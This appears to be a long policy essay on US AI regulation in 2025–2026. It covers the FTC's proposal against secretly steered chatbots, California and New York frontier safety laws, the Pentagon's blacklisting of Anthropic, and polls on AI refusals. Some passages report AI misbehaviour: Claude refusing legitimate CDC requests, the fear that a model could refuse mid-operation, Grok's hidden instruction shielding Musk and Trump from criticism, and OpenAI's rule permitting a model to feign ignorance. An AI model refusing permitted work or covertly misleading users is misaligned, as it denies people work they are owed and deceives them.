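3. A company that secretly steers its system towards another goal, such as an ideological one, deceives them. Honest mistakes caused by the limits of the technology generally don't count.
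4. The company's reason for steering makes no difference. It may still be breaking federal law if it acted to comply with a state law.
5. A state law that requires such deception conflicts with federal law, so federal law displaces it.

A company can avoid liability by disclosing what it is doing. The law firm blog Inside Privacy (2026) explains that the disclosure must be prominent enough to change what customers expect, so a line in the terms of service is not sufficient.

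The proposal comes closer than any other federal measure to regulating the safety training of chatbots sold to the public. Before the proposal, the administration had only told agencies what to buy. Rozen and Godoy (2026) report in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that it could apply to companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminating against particular groups.

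The disclosure remedy, however, undermines the claim that federal law displaces state law here. Federal law can displace a state law without an explicit provision if nobody can obey both, or if the state law obstructs Congress's purpose. Moriarty, a lawyer who advised the FTC's previous chair, Lina Khan, points out that a company could have obeyed both the FTC and Colorado's original law, which did not require secrecy, by telling customers about the adjustment. That leaves obstruction as the only ground for displacing the state law, and the FTC's current chair, Andrew Ferguson, called that theory "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general.

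The commission seems to know that this part is weak. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) wrote only that federal law displaces a state law "to the extent it conflicts" with a federal scheme, which is true by definition. It also knew that Colorado had changed the law since Trump attacked it. The summary reprinted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) refers to the "recently revised" act.

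### Objections from defenders of free speech

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agrees with the FTC that state AI laws like Colorado's threaten free speech, because developers make editorial decisions when they choose training data or withhold an answer. But it thinks the FTC's remedy could be worse. Americans disagree about race, immigration, guns and much else, so any chatbot will fail to meet the expectations of millions of people. Cato argues that officials would end up enforcing the current government's expectations, and that a later FTC could enforce the opposite ones.

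*Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026) makes a more legal version of the argument, which is that the FTC has authority over commercial speech, such as advertising, and most of what a chatbot writes isn't commercial. In 2004 activists asked the commission to investigate Fox News for calling itself "Fair and Balanced". Timothy Muris, its Republican chair at the time, declined because he saw no way to judge the slogan without judging the news. Encyclopedia publishers made grander promises than AI companies do. A century ago, the publisher of the *Encyclopedia Americana* promised that it would be free of political or religious bias "of any kind", but the FTC has only ever pursued encyclopedia publishers over their sales methods.

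EFF reached the same conclusion from the other side of politics. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, EFF's Noble and Tsukayama (2026) write that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth". EFF also signed *Comments* (2026) with Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future, and it wants the FTC to withdraw the proposal.

All of these critics worry mainly about officials judging answers. A narrower version of the FTC's theory might avoid that objection. Moriarty reads the legal part of the proposal as covering companies' statements about their models, not the models' answers. If a company promised that it gave its chatbot no political instructions but secretly gave it some, the FTC could prove the lie by comparing the promise with the instructions, without deciding whether any answer was true.

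The best public example of hidden steering is xAI's Grok. xAI advertises it as "truth-seeking", a phrase the FTC quotes in its proposal, yet a hidden instruction in February 2025 protected Musk and Trump from criticism. The FTC's hypothetical examples instead involve companies pursuing "equity" or correcting "historical injustices". If the FTC had been worried about hidden steering in general, it would have had reason to mention Grok's instruction.

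Cato also argues that some safeguards against severe harm would count as steering users away from the answer they expected. Its example is Anthropic's Fable 5 model, whose use the Trump administration blocked earlier in 2026 over security concerns. Anthropic re-released the model with stronger classifiers that pass some dangerous questions to less capable models. The example isn't ideal, since a company that announces such safeguards isn't hiding them.

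OpenAI's rule that its model may feign ignorance about chemical weapons is a better example. OpenAI discloses the rule in its Model Spec, but few customers read that document, and telling the user at the time would defeat the rule's purpose. The FTC probably wouldn't sue over it, but the proposal has no clear exception for severe harm, and a final version should have one.

The FTC still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August 2026. Even a final statement wouldn't bind the courts, because it would only describe how the commission intends to use its existing powers.

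### Free speech claims against other content laws

xAI has also used free speech arguments against laws that have nothing to do with diversity. In July 2026 it sued Minnesota over a ban on "nudification" tools, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. The company argued that the ban restricts speech because of its content and covers too much. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a federal judge refused to block the law in September, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and hadn't shown irreparable harm. The company appealed.

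xAI had earlier sued California over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. One of its claims was that the state was compelling it to speak. Americans can make this argument against almost any law that requires a company to publish something, whatever its subject. It is therefore a possible threat to frontier safety laws, most of which rely on disclosure.

### California's SB 1047

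California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, was the first major attempt at a frontier safety law in the United States. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued a developer whose failure to take care led to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill contained no rule about what a chatbot may say on politics, race or sex.

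Very little of the fierce opposition to the bill concerned speech. OpenAI wrote that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle such risks. Investors and academics feared the bill would harm open models, because developers can't shut down copies that others have downloaded. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether their use was risky, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

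Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, made almost the opposite complaint to the censorship charge. She wrote that the bill concentrated on hypothetical catastrophes and neglected misinformation and discrimination. Conservatives who disliked content rules could have counted that neglect in the bill's favour.

Musk seems not to have seen the bill as censorship. In August 2024 he called it a "tough call" but said California should probably pass it. He had been attacking "woke AI" for almost two years by then, and the bill would have applied to his own company. The company later sued Colorado on free speech grounds. Musk's choices prove little about other critics, but they show that someone can object to "woke AI" and still support a law regulating AI.

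There was a free-speech argument against SB 1047. Courts in the 1990s had treated publishing encryption software as protected speech, and some advocates of open models wanted the same protection for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare that there is no such general right, because weights mostly make a machine work and communicate little to a human reader. Neither OpenAI nor Newsom relied on the free-speech argument. It also differs from the complaint about "woke" chatbots, because it concerns the developer's freedom to publish a model, not the model's refusals.

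### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom signed a less strict law, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. Companies decide what the framework contains, but the state can penalise them if they don't follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who report safety concerns. Anthropic endorsed the bill. Trade groups objected that it duplicated other rules and would add to the patchwork of state laws, and OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead.

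SB 53 is more exposed to a compelled speech claim than SB 1047 was, because it requires companies to publish information. In September 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined hate speech and misinformation, because the judges thought it forced the companies to take positions on contested subjects. SB 53 should be easier to defend than that law, since a report on how a company guards against biological weapons is much less politically contentious.

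New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which requires large developers to have safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Legislators passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to SB 53, then signed it that December, barely a week after Trump's order against state AI laws. A political fund backed by AI investors and executives campaigned against the act's sponsor, Alex Bores, arguing that such laws create a patchwork of state rules and help China.

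California has since gone further. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the state will certify independent organisations to check companies' safety claims, and that in September 2026 Newsom told officials to propose outside evaluations and wider reporting of "loss-of-control incidents".

### The attempt to stop states from regulating AI

The censorship charge can still hurt frontier safety laws if it helps override state AI laws in general. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI regulation, as part of Trump's budget bill. It would have blocked enforcement of Colorado's law and any state frontier safety law. Supporters mostly argued that conflicting state rules would slow American companies and let China catch up.

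The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the effort, said it could let big technology companies go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". The mention of conservatives refers to the old complaint that technology companies suppress conservative views, which Blackburn treated as a reason to let states regulate AI companies. Other opponents wanted to protect children, musicians and the powers of the states, and these arguments probably mattered more to the result. But anger about censorship evidently doesn't always lead politicians to oppose regulation.

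Trump drew the opposite lesson and called for a single federal standard. In November 2025, when Republicans were trying to add a moratorium on state AI laws to a defence bill, he wrote that some states were embedding DEI in models and producing "Woke AI", and asked his followers whether they remembered the Black George Washington. The attempt to add the moratorium also failed, and Trump then issued the executive order.

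A leaked draft of the order also attacked SB 53, but as a burdensome law based on speculation about catastrophe. The final text doesn't single out SB 53. It directs the Commerce Department to look for state laws that alter "truthful outputs" and laws that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The disclosure category could include a frontier safety law.

Trump used the censorship charge against Colorado to help justify a policy that could also override SB 53 and RAISE. How much the charge helped is uncertain. The House had voted for the moratorium mainly on economic grounds, and industry would have wanted one national standard even without the controversy over Gemini's images. The charge gave conservatives who distrust big technology companies a reason to support something those companies wanted, but it failed to persuade such conservatives in the Senate.

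### Federal vetting and Amodei's plan

By 2026 the federal government was restricting frontier models and planning to review them for security risks. Its block on Fable 5 led Anthropic to make the model refuse to answer more questions. Jim Jordan's subcommittee had counted even the inspection of new models as censorship, and by that reasoning officials who push a company into adding refusals are censors too. Yet Cato describes the block in a comment devoted to free speech and does not object to it.

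In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would go much further than SB 53. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators stationed inside the leading companies. Under the proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

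David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was seeking rules that would hold back its competitors (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Sacks had made the censorship charge in 2023, but he may have left it out here because it didn't fit. The plan would limit how companies train powerful models and does not concern political answers. An accusation of self-interest also works well against a company that had just sold shares to the public. Musk had backed Amodei's call in September for a slowdown.

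Politicians and companies generally call a law censorship when it affects what a model says about people or groups, or what pictures it makes. They rarely say this of laws limited to catastrophic risk. The main exception is Biden's 2023 executive order, which combined safety tests with civil rights measures. Republicans attacked the order as a whole.

This suggests that legislators can protect a frontier safety law by keeping rules about bias and content out of it. Connecticut's new AI law will test this because it covers hiring software, companion chatbots, labels for AI-generated content and frontier models together, so a campaign against one part could easily damage the others.

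| Law or proposal | Harm addressed | Main objections | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | Discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters | Cost and innovation at first; later, forced ideology and false answers | Replaced before it took effect |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (2026) | The same, mainly through notices and explanations | Short deadlines, cost and overlap with other laws; Cato and the FTC still object to its effect on answers | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
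| Minnesota "nudification" ban (2026) | Fake nude images of real people | Free speech | Judge refused to block it; xAI appealed |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Catastrophes caused by the most expensive models | Innovation, open models, regulation by size instead of use | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Catastrophic risk from frontier models | Duplication and conflicting state rules | Signed September 2025 |
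| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Catastrophic risk from frontier models | Conflicting state rules, competition with China | Signed December 2025, after changes |
| Moratorium on state AI laws (2025) | None; meant to relieve companies of conflicting rules | Children's safety, artists' rights, states' powers, technology companies' treatment of conservatives | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Amodei's plan (2026) | Severe harm from frontier models, including models that help build stronger ones | Regulatory capture | Proposal only |

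## What happened when limits on military use were called "woke"?

Critics mostly did not call frontier safety laws censorship, but in 2026 President Trump applied a closely related label, "woke", to a company that limited military use of its AI. On February 27, he called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. He objected that Anthropic would not let the military use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. Until then, critics had mostly used "woke" for chatbots whose answers they found slanted.

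### Two limits in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration has renamed the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin gives the fullest account of what followed in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). She describes three layers of protection on Claude, which the public argument often ran together:

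- Training makes Claude more likely to follow human values and intentions.
- Separate safeguards watch for harmful activity and can sometimes block it. In Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, they only record risk scores, which Anthropic can't see.
- A usage policy lists things the customer agrees not to do.

The two disputed limits were part of Anthropic's usage policy, which already allowed the military to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. Lin calls the policy "purely contractual", because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude. The dispute therefore began over what the Pentagon had promised as a customer, and had little to do with safety training.

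Lin's ruling mentions one episode in 2025 in which the ordinary commercial version of Claude did refuse some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and Lin found no sign that anyone there thought the company had acted maliciously.

### From a negotiation to a blacklist

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff. It told Anthropic to drop every usage limit and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

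Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required such a clause in the department's AI contracts in a memo of January 9, 2026. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he rejected models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers. He separately demanded models without usage rules that limit lawful military applications. Three days later, in a speech at SpaceX in Texas, he combined the two complaints, promising that the Pentagon's AI "will not be woke" and that the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

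Hegseth was milder in private. When he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a designation Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. Lin later remarked that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

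Amodei said publicly on February 26 that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. Trump posted his order the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out. Hegseth then published a post accusing Anthropic of "corporate virtue-signaling" and "Silicon Valley ideology". He announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even outside defence.

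Anthropic received the formal paperwork for the designation on March 4. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and said "we are very close here".

### What "woke" referred to

Neither Trump nor Hegseth complained in his post about an answer Claude had given. Anthropic's own tests of political bias, published three months earlier, had found Claude about as even-handed as xAI's Grok. So the label "woke" was now being applied to the limits a company set on its model's use, rather than to the model's answers. Hegseth also mocked "effective altruism", the movement that worries about an AI catastrophe. A senior official was now using the language of the culture war to attack people concerned with severe risks, which was closer to the backlash Paul Christiano feared in 2022 than anything in the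 argument over poems.

The limits alone may not explain why Anthropic was called "woke". In a leaked internal memo, Amodei gave other reasons for the Pentagon's hostility, including that Anthropic had supported AI regulation and hadn't supported Trump. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the blacklisting and said it had protections against the same two uses, but Trump did not call OpenAI woke. Amodei thought those protections were "safety theater", so the two companies' terms may have differed more than OpenAI suggested. Even so, the comparison makes it likely that "woke" was partly a judgment on Anthropic's politics.

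The label also doesn't seem to have caused the dispute. The Pentagon wanted the same clause from every supplier, and would presumably have wanted it from a conservative company too. The word may have made harsh treatment easier to justify in public, but officials still sought a deal, judging by Michael's email.

### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon mainly argued that the elected president and Congress should decide how the military uses AI, not Amodei, whom nobody elected. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, the company's leaders told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits, which would alarm anyone planning for a missile attack. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's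 lawyer, Sharon Swingle, also warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes a similar case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

The Pentagon also denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic had ruled out. According to the radio station WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and didn't want weapons that operate without human involvement.

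Amodei agreed that the military, not a company, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He defended the limit on autonomous weapons by saying Claude wasn't reliable enough to control lethal weapons alone, given the harm a mistake could do. On the surveillance limit, he argued that existing law was written before AI could assemble scattered data about millions of people, so "lawful" surveillance might cover far more than legislators had considered. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

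The reply on surveillance is good, and a similar one applies to weapons. No federal statute bans fully autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a defense secretary can rewrite it. Parnell was describing current policy, while Anthropic wanted a promise that would hold even if the policy changed. The Pentagon objected to exactly that, with some reason, since a future government might need to respond to an enemy that uses such weapons. Congress could settle this by legislating on both uses, which would meet the democratic objection better than a contract or Hegseth's discretion.

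The democratic argument justifies the government buying from another supplier, but it doesn't justify making a company that produces army boots stop using Claude in its accounts department. At the appeal hearing, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, said the government could simply stop doing business with Anthropic if it didn't trust the model.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. In San Francisco, Lin suspended the measures on March 26. On August 27 she struck them down, including Trump's government-wide ban and the ban on contractors. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, but ruled that officials had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising them in public. She cited Trump's phrases "WOKE COMPANY" and "Leftwing nut jobs" as part of the evidence of motive, so the label hurt the government's case in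 her court. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the Pentagon's decision reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and make important operations fail.

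A contract clause can't shut down a model in the middle of an operation. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic couldn't access or alter Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. Trained behaviour could cause a model to fail mid-operation, however. The case came to concern safety training when the Pentagon's lawyers stopped relying on the idea of a remote off switch and said instead that Anthropic might secretly change a future model in advance to reflect "its moral and policy judgments".

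Lin saw no evidence that Anthropic had done or planned this, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. The worry is still reasonable, because trained refusals vary with wording, so a model can pass every test and still refuse an unusual request in the field. More testing and a backup model would address that risk, and the Pentagon would need both with any supplier.

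Some critics of AI censorship supported Anthropic over Trump. FIRE, whose president had told Congress that ChatGPT was biased against Republicans, filed a brief for Anthropic with EFF and the Cato Institute. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, also filed one, with a group that included Dean Ball, who had helped write Trump's AI plan. Both briefs are in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of the case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

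For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of the purchases that the second law covers, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

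The administration has been divided throughout. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's Mythos model by April. In September, a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that its position on safety could bring "political backlash" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

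### What pollsters asked

Four organisations published polls about the dispute or the issues behind it, all within about two weeks. The earliest is *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from ITIF, a think tank partly funded by technology companies. The polling firm Morning Consult ran it on February 25, two days before Trump's post. *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) reports a poll that Data for Progress, a progressive pollster, ran for Demand Progress, a group that campaigns against surveillance. Rocco (2026), in *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*, reports a Morning Consult poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose president had signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the blacklisting. The last is Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies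 and Military Use* (2026).

| Poll | Date (2026) and sample | Question, shortened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | February 25; 1,976 adults | Do companies have a responsibility to set limits, even if the government wants to use their products differently? | 67% yes (Republicans 65%) |
| ITIF | Same | Should companies be allowed to restrict use, or be required to give the military full access? | 53% allowed (Republicans 43%), 29% required |
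| Demand Progress | March 6–8; 1,251 likely voters | Should the government be able to compel unrestricted access for military operations? | 53% no |
| Demand Progress | Same | The same, for analysing Americans' personal data | 66% no (Republicans 52%) |
| Rocco | March 6–8; 2,200 adults | Should decisions to use lethal force involve meaningful human judgment? | 75% yes |
| Rocco | Same | Are you concerned that AI could enable unprecedented government surveillance? | 76% yes |
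| Change Research | March 8–12; 1,541 registered voters | Who should decide if a company doesn't want the military to use its AI for some purposes? | 42% company, 23% compromise, 17% military |
| Change Research | Same | Do you side with Anthropic or with Hegseth? | 47% Anthropic (Republicans 14%), 31% Hegseth (Republicans 62%) |

Most people liked the limits, but that doesn't mean they agreed with Anthropic about who should set them. The poll questions for Americans for Responsible Innovation are the least useful on this point. The Pentagon also said it wanted humans involved and no mass surveillance, so a respondent could answer yes to both questions and still side with Hegseth.

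Republican support for company limits fell as the questions became more pointed. In the ITIF poll, 65% of Republicans said companies have a responsibility to set limits, but only 43% would let them restrict use when the alternative was full access for the military. By 54% to 29%, Republicans supported using emergency laws to force a company to comply. Many evidently hold the compatible views that a company should act responsibly and that the government should be able to overrule it.

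Some wording also favoured one side. Change Research told voters that Anthropic's rules were meant "to prevent misuse", and that Hegseth thought companies must support national defence "without conditions". The words "compel" and "unrestricted" in the Demand Progress questions make the government's position sound harsh.

### What the polls can show about the label

Republicans were asked different questions before and after Trump's post, so the change in their answers is not good evidence that his attack had a large effect. On February 25, among Republicans who had heard of the dispute, 44% called penalising Anthropic necessary for national security and 39% called it overreach. Two weeks later, 62% sided with Hegseth and 14% with Anthropic.

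The ITIF and Change Research polls asked different questions of different groups. ITIF asked about a penalty and put the question only to adults who knew of the dispute. Change Research described the dispute to registered voters, then asked them to choose between a company and Hegseth, a member of a Republican president's cabinet. Naming Hegseth could by itself have moved many Republicans. ITIF's group was also small, probably a few hundred people, so its five-point gap could easily be chance.

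Most people had hardly followed the story. In ITIF's poll, 56% had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about it, and 12% had heard "a lot". More will have heard about it after Trump's post, but the "woke" label can't have changed the minds of people who never heard it. The attack may also have had little effect on support for the limits themselves. A week after the post, 52% of Republicans opposed letting the government force companies to help analyse citizens' data. However, there is no result for the same question from before the post, so we can't tell whether that figure had fallen.

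A proper test would vary the label, and none of the four polls is known to have done so. A researcher could give randomly chosen Republicans one of three descriptions of the dispute: one that leaves Trump out, one in which he opposes Anthropic's limits, and one in which he also calls the company "woke". Detecting a five-point effect reliably would take about 1,600 Republicans for each description, far more than any of these polls included. The second description matters most because an attack by Trump without the word might have moved Republicans just as far.

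## What do people want AI models to refuse?

The public doesn't object to AI refusals as broadly as the censorship charge assumes. Large majorities in the United States and Britain want AI tools to refuse dangerous or abusive uses when pollsters name them, and many Americans favour some refusals that companies don't impose. Americans are more divided over restrictions meant to make AI fairer, and people dislike it when a chatbot refuses a harmless question.

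### Uses that most people would forbid

At the start of 2026, X users were getting Musk's chatbot Grok to "undress" women and, in some reported cases, apparent children in photographs. The polling firm YouGov asked people in Britain and the United States about this and other things AI tools might do.

YouGov's *AI tools should not be allowed to make undressed images, say Britons* found that between 92% and 97% of people in Britain supported existing guardrails against sexual images of children, sexual images of adults who haven't consented, hate speech, and instructions for self-harm, weapons or illegal drugs. A smaller majority, 72%, would forbid realistic images of public figures, while 12% would allow them.

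Americans were a little more permissive. YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) reports a poll of 1,133 adult citizens, of whom 84% would forbid hate speech against protected groups and 87% instructions for making illegal drugs. On most other uses the two parties gave similar answers:

| Use | Would allow | Would forbid | Democrats who would forbid | Republicans who would forbid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
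| Instructions for making weapons | 7% | 81% | 89% | 80% |
| "Undressed" images of real adults, without nudity | 9% | 80% | 83% | 80% |
| Recommending how people should vote | 11% | 73% | 74% | 78% |
| Realistic images of public figures | 18% | 63% | 65% | 67% |
| Medical information without a diagnosis or treatment plan | 27% | 54% | 59% | 53% |
| Personalised legal advice | 27% | 49% | 52% | 49% |
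| Advice on investments and finance | 40% | 35% | 36% | 36% |

The medical result is surprising because chatbots routinely give out that kind of information, and some of the 54% have presumably asked for it themselves. Respondents give up nothing when they forbid something in a survey, so these figures probably overstate how much restriction people would tolerate in practice.

The answers on voting matter more for the censorship charge, because Republicans favour this restriction on political speech slightly more than Democrats do. The restriction fits both OpenAI's rule against taking sides on contested questions and the conservative complaint that chatbots take sides.

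YouGov's labels make agreement easy, however. Hardly anyone will tell a pollster that they want more hate speech, but people disagree about what counts as hate speech. YouGov's list includes nothing that would test this disagreement, such as whether a chatbot should write a post against transgender women competing in women's sport.

### Four reasons to change an answer

For *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans online in March 2024 about a developer's reasons for adjusting what a model says. They used quotas for age and sex in both countries, for party in the United States and for region in Germany. The American survey began on March 1, eight days after Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people.

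Participants rated how important four criteria were to them when choosing an AI service, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important). The averages were:

| Goal | What participants read, shortened | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The service consistently gives accurate and reliable results | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Safety | Measures prevent illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
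| Less bias | Efforts to reduce bias and ensure fairness across groups | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Aspirational portrayals | The AI encourages positive values and portrays an aspirational view of society | 4.55 | 4.43 |

The fourth goal is close to what critics accused Google of pursuing with its images of diverse popes and founders, but it still scored above the midpoint of the scale in both countries. Americans rated the first three goals higher than Germans did. Their ratings of the fourth did not differ significantly after adjusting for differences between the two samples.

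Politics made less difference than one might expect from the argument in Washington. Across both countries, people who leaned towards the Democrats or the German Greens rated each goal about 0.2 points higher than other people did, all else being equal. Within the United States, party made no clear difference except on aspirational portrayals, which Democratic leaners rated 0.26 points higher. Participants also placed themselves on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. Ideology mattered most for reducing bias, where each step towards the conservative end lowered the rating by 0.11 points.

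The American results imply that a liberal who leans Democratic, at 2 on the ideology scale, would rate bias reduction about half a point higher than an otherwise similar conservative who doesn't, at 6. The liberal would also rate safety about a third of a point higher, accuracy a quarter and aspirational portrayals a fifth. For safety, neither party nor ideology taken separately had an effect that we can distinguish from chance. The gap between men and women was larger than any of these, with women rating safety 0.69 points higher and bias reduction 0.53 points higher.

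Jungherr and Rauchfleisch write that ideology particularly influences Americans' views of aspirational portrayals, but their results for each country don't support this. Germans on the right rated such portrayals lower than Germans on the left did, while American conservatives and liberals with the same party leaning rated them about equally. The American result is surprising so soon after the controversy over Gemini's pictures, although the survey question didn't mention race or history, and conservatives may have had different "positive societal values" in mind.

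Support for free speech didn't make people hostile to restrictions either. In Germany, participants who agreed more strongly that everyone should be free to say publicly what they believe, however controversial, rated all four goals higher. In the United States, they rated accuracy higher and the other three goals no differently. This contrasts with social media, where *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, by Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues, found that both ideology and support for free speech shape what people in ten countries want platforms to do. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people may not regard a chatbot's output as speech at all. Another explanation for the German result is that some people give high ratings whatever the question.

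Experience with AI had no clear effect on how Americans rated accuracy, safety or bias reduction, though frequent users valued aspirational portrayals more. In Germany, where 27% of participants never used AI, compared with 11% in the United States, frequent users rated all four goals higher. If refusals were turning regular users against safety measures, frequent users would probably rate safety lower. But the people most annoyed by refusals may have stopped using chatbots, and a survey taken at one moment can't show whether they did.

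The bigger weakness is that respondents didn't have to make trade-offs. A person can rate both accuracy and safety at 7 without saying which should take priority when a truthful answer is also dangerous, or which refusals they would accept for a safer model.

### Speech by people and speech by machines

A much wider survey gives some support to the idea that people hold machines to a different standard. In October 2024, YouGov and its partners questioned people in 33 countries for The Future of Free Speech (2025), the think tank that commissioned Greene and Shapiro's test of chatbots. Majorities in every country supported free speech in general, but far fewer people supported letting people use AI to produce offensive material.

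Tolerance varied with the type of content. No more than 38% of respondents in any country approved of deepfakes (realistic fake pictures, video or audio) of politicians. Fewer than half in every country accepted AI content that offends religious beliefs or insults the national flag, according to FIRE's *People want AI regulation*, an article by the think tank's director, Jacob Mchangama. Mchangama told the reporter Angele Latham that most Americans would let people insult the flag, but that far fewer would let them use AI to do it.

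The countries that most support free speech aren't necessarily the most permissive about AI. Norway and Denmark ranked first and second for general support for free speech, and Pakistan ranked near the bottom. Yet NextShark's *Less young Americans support free speech, global survey finds* reports that Pakistan and India were among the most permissive towards AI-generated speech. This may be because people who are hopeful about AI object less to what it produces, whatever they think about free speech.

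The United States ranked ninth. Americans are unusually tolerant of offensive posts by people. In a separate survey, University of Oxford's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms, global survey shows*, 29% of Americans would let social media users post offensive content to criticise particular groups, compared with 17% across all the countries. But only 21.5% of Americans tolerated AI content such as deepfakes of politicians, and 53% wanted the government to regulate AI-generated speech, according to Reason's *Survey*. In every country except Taiwan, the most popular option was for governments and technology companies to share responsibility for regulating AI-generated speech. People were more willing to let companies regulate social media on their own, or to leave it unregulated.

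Mchangama calls the public's preference "Preemptive Safetyism" and fears that it will let companies and governments control what people can read. The finding is more believable because it comes from an organisation that campaigns for free expression and had no reason to exaggerate the demand for restrictions.

The survey also indicates that a partisan dispute over chatbots would be sharpest on statements that offend minority groups. Among Trump voters, 76% would let people make such statements, compared with 54% of Harris voters, whereas 89% of both groups would let people criticise the government. These answers concern human speakers, but a rule against offensive content in a chatbot raises the same disagreement.

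### The rule on federal contracts

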